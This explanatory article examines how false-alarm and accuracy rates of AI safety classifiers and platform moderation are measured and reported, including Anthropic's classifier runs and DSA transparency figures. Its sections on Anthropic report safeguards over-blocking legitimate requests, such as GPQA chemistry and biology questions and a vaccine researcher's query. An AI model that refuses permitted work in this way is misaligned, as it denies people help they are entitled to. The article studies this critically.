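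*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run at the AI company Anthropic, which tested a cascade of classifiers on traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The cascade is meant to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

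This rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% that the paper's comparison table gives for the previous generation of classifiers. The paper contrasts it with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but took far more compute to run.

The 0.05% flag rate includes correct flags, so it is a maximum for the false-alarm rate. It doesn't measure precision. The system would flag 500 of a million queries, and anywhere from none to all of those 500 might be harmful.

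### Drift

A classifier's results can change because the content, the policy or the model has changed. The total number of flags is a poor warning sign. If harmful messages on the chat service fell by half, to 500 a day, total flags would fall by only 4%, from 10,890 to 10,445, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Precision would drop from 8% to 4% even though the classifier hadn't changed.

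If the policy and the scores on a fixed set of old messages haven't changed, a shift in the scores of live messages probably comes from their content. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested automatic alarms for such shifts on four classifiers. The alarms detected 91.5% of the shifts and also went off in 5.6% of the control streams, which had no shift. Results were best for Llama Guard, with 95.0% detection and 3.0% false alarms. An alarm only shows that something has changed, so someone still has to label a fresh sample to find out whether errors have increased.

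Outsiders have much less information. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy gives the example of Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity, which roughly doubled in late 2024 to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Wrongful removals probably rose, but outsiders can't tell from these counts by how much, or whether a new policy, a new classifier or a surge in pornography caused the increase in actions.

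### What Anthropic has published

When a classifier fires on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the system usually hands the request to a less capable model, a step the company calls a fallback. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that restrictions on using the model to develop frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

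| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Queries flagged in the silent run | All queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback | Early Fable 5 sessions |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by one restriction (estimate) | All traffic |
| 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks | Fallbacks before the update |

The rates in the first two rows differ by a factor of a hundred, but they aren't directly comparable because Fable 5's rate is per session and the earlier system's is per query. A session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries and 5% of sessions had exactly one fallback, the rate per query would be 0.25%. The two systems also cover different topics. Fallback rates don't count every block, since Anthropic refuses some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

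The 85% is a relative figure, like OpenAI's estimate that its CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer images, so it doesn't show how many fallbacks remain. It also counts both mistaken and intended blocks. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and after the update Anthropic still blocks queries about virology and molecular design as dual-use. A vaccine researcher whose question triggers a fallback would call that a false alarm, but by Anthropic's definition the classifier worked correctly.

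Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 comes closest to measuring a real false-alarm rate. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each model's safeguards would block. The denominator therefore contains only harmless sessions, as defined by Anthropic's policy and judged by the language model. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's but more than Claude Opus 5's.

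An average over all traffic can also hide heavy blocking of a small group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports false alarms on 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Similarly, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on the hardest GPQA questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards were on. Few users ask such questions, so wrongly blocking them would barely raise the error rate for all traffic.

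### Accuracy under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. A standard template, in force since July 2025, asks for accuracy, precision and recall, and for the method behind them. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. (Reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.)

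| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | About 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | About 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
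| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | Impossible |

The platforms didn't report the last column. It follows from the other three if a platform calculated them all on one set of items:

harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The numerator is the share of all items that the classifier got wrong, and the denominator is the number of errors per harmful item. Rounding makes some results imprecise, particularly LinkedIn's, but it can't explain differences this large. Facebook's figures fit a stream of mostly harmless posts. TikTok's fit a collection in which nearly everything breaks the rules, perhaps because the content had already been flagged. High precision is easy to achieve on such a collection, so these numbers don't show whether TikTok's classifier is better or worse than Facebook's.

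Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy must be at least 0.896, but the reported accuracy is lower. Snapchat may have used different samples for different measures, or averaged over countries in a way that means this minimum no longer applies. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original a month after publication, so anyone quoting these figures should record which version they used.

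YouTube's automated systems had a recall of 0.0015 on user content, meaning they caught about one or two of every thousand violating items. Their accuracy was 0.9892, about the same as that of a classifier that never flagged anything. Recall for ads was 0.9996, so the low figure for user content may reflect how YouTube defined a miss more than how well its filters work.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions in the second half were later confirmed as accurate. That figure matches TikTok's precision in the template, which lists its accuracy as 91.8%. The newer total also includes comments for the first time. The fall from 99.2% to 97.6% may therefore come entirely from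 a change in what TikTok counted.

Users often can't find out how well a classifier performs in their own language. The law requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest didn't break its figures down by language or country.

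Even comparing the volume of moderation decisions across platforms seems harder than the European Commission suggests when it says the template makes this easy. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions that the platform took on its own initiative under its terms (excluding ads), while the EU's public database of individual decisions contains 0.17 million.

### What an outsider would need

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act asks companies what happened but never asks them to commit to a target in advance. It also leaves "accuracy" undefined. A company could define it as the share of decisions that no appeal overturned, and then no number of successful appeals could contradict the figure, because the figure already consists of them. Their proposals cover much of what an outsider would need to see:

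| What the company publishes | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The content, languages, dates, policy and model version covered | To know what the figure applies to |
| Raw counts, including how many decisions users could appeal | To recalculate the rate |
| How it chose the sample and who labelled it | To judge which errors the sample would miss |
| Successful appeals and confirmed reports for the same decisions | To check the minimum number of errors |
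| A target fixed beforehand, separately from appeal results | To tell whether the company met it |

An AI developer would also need to state whether it counts queries or sessions, and whether a deliberate safety margin counts as an error.

These disclosures can expose an unreliable figure, but to confirm that a figure is reliable, someone outside the company has to draw a random sample of both flagged and passed content and label it independently. A partial precedent is Analysis Group's 2021 review, commissioned by Google, of the sampling behind YouTube's estimate of how many views go to videos that break its rules. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a way to request data from the largest platforms, and Davy suggests using it to examine the error rates that companies calculate internally.

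Private chatbot conversations are harder to share, but an auditor could draw and label a sample inside the company and publish only the counts and margins of error.
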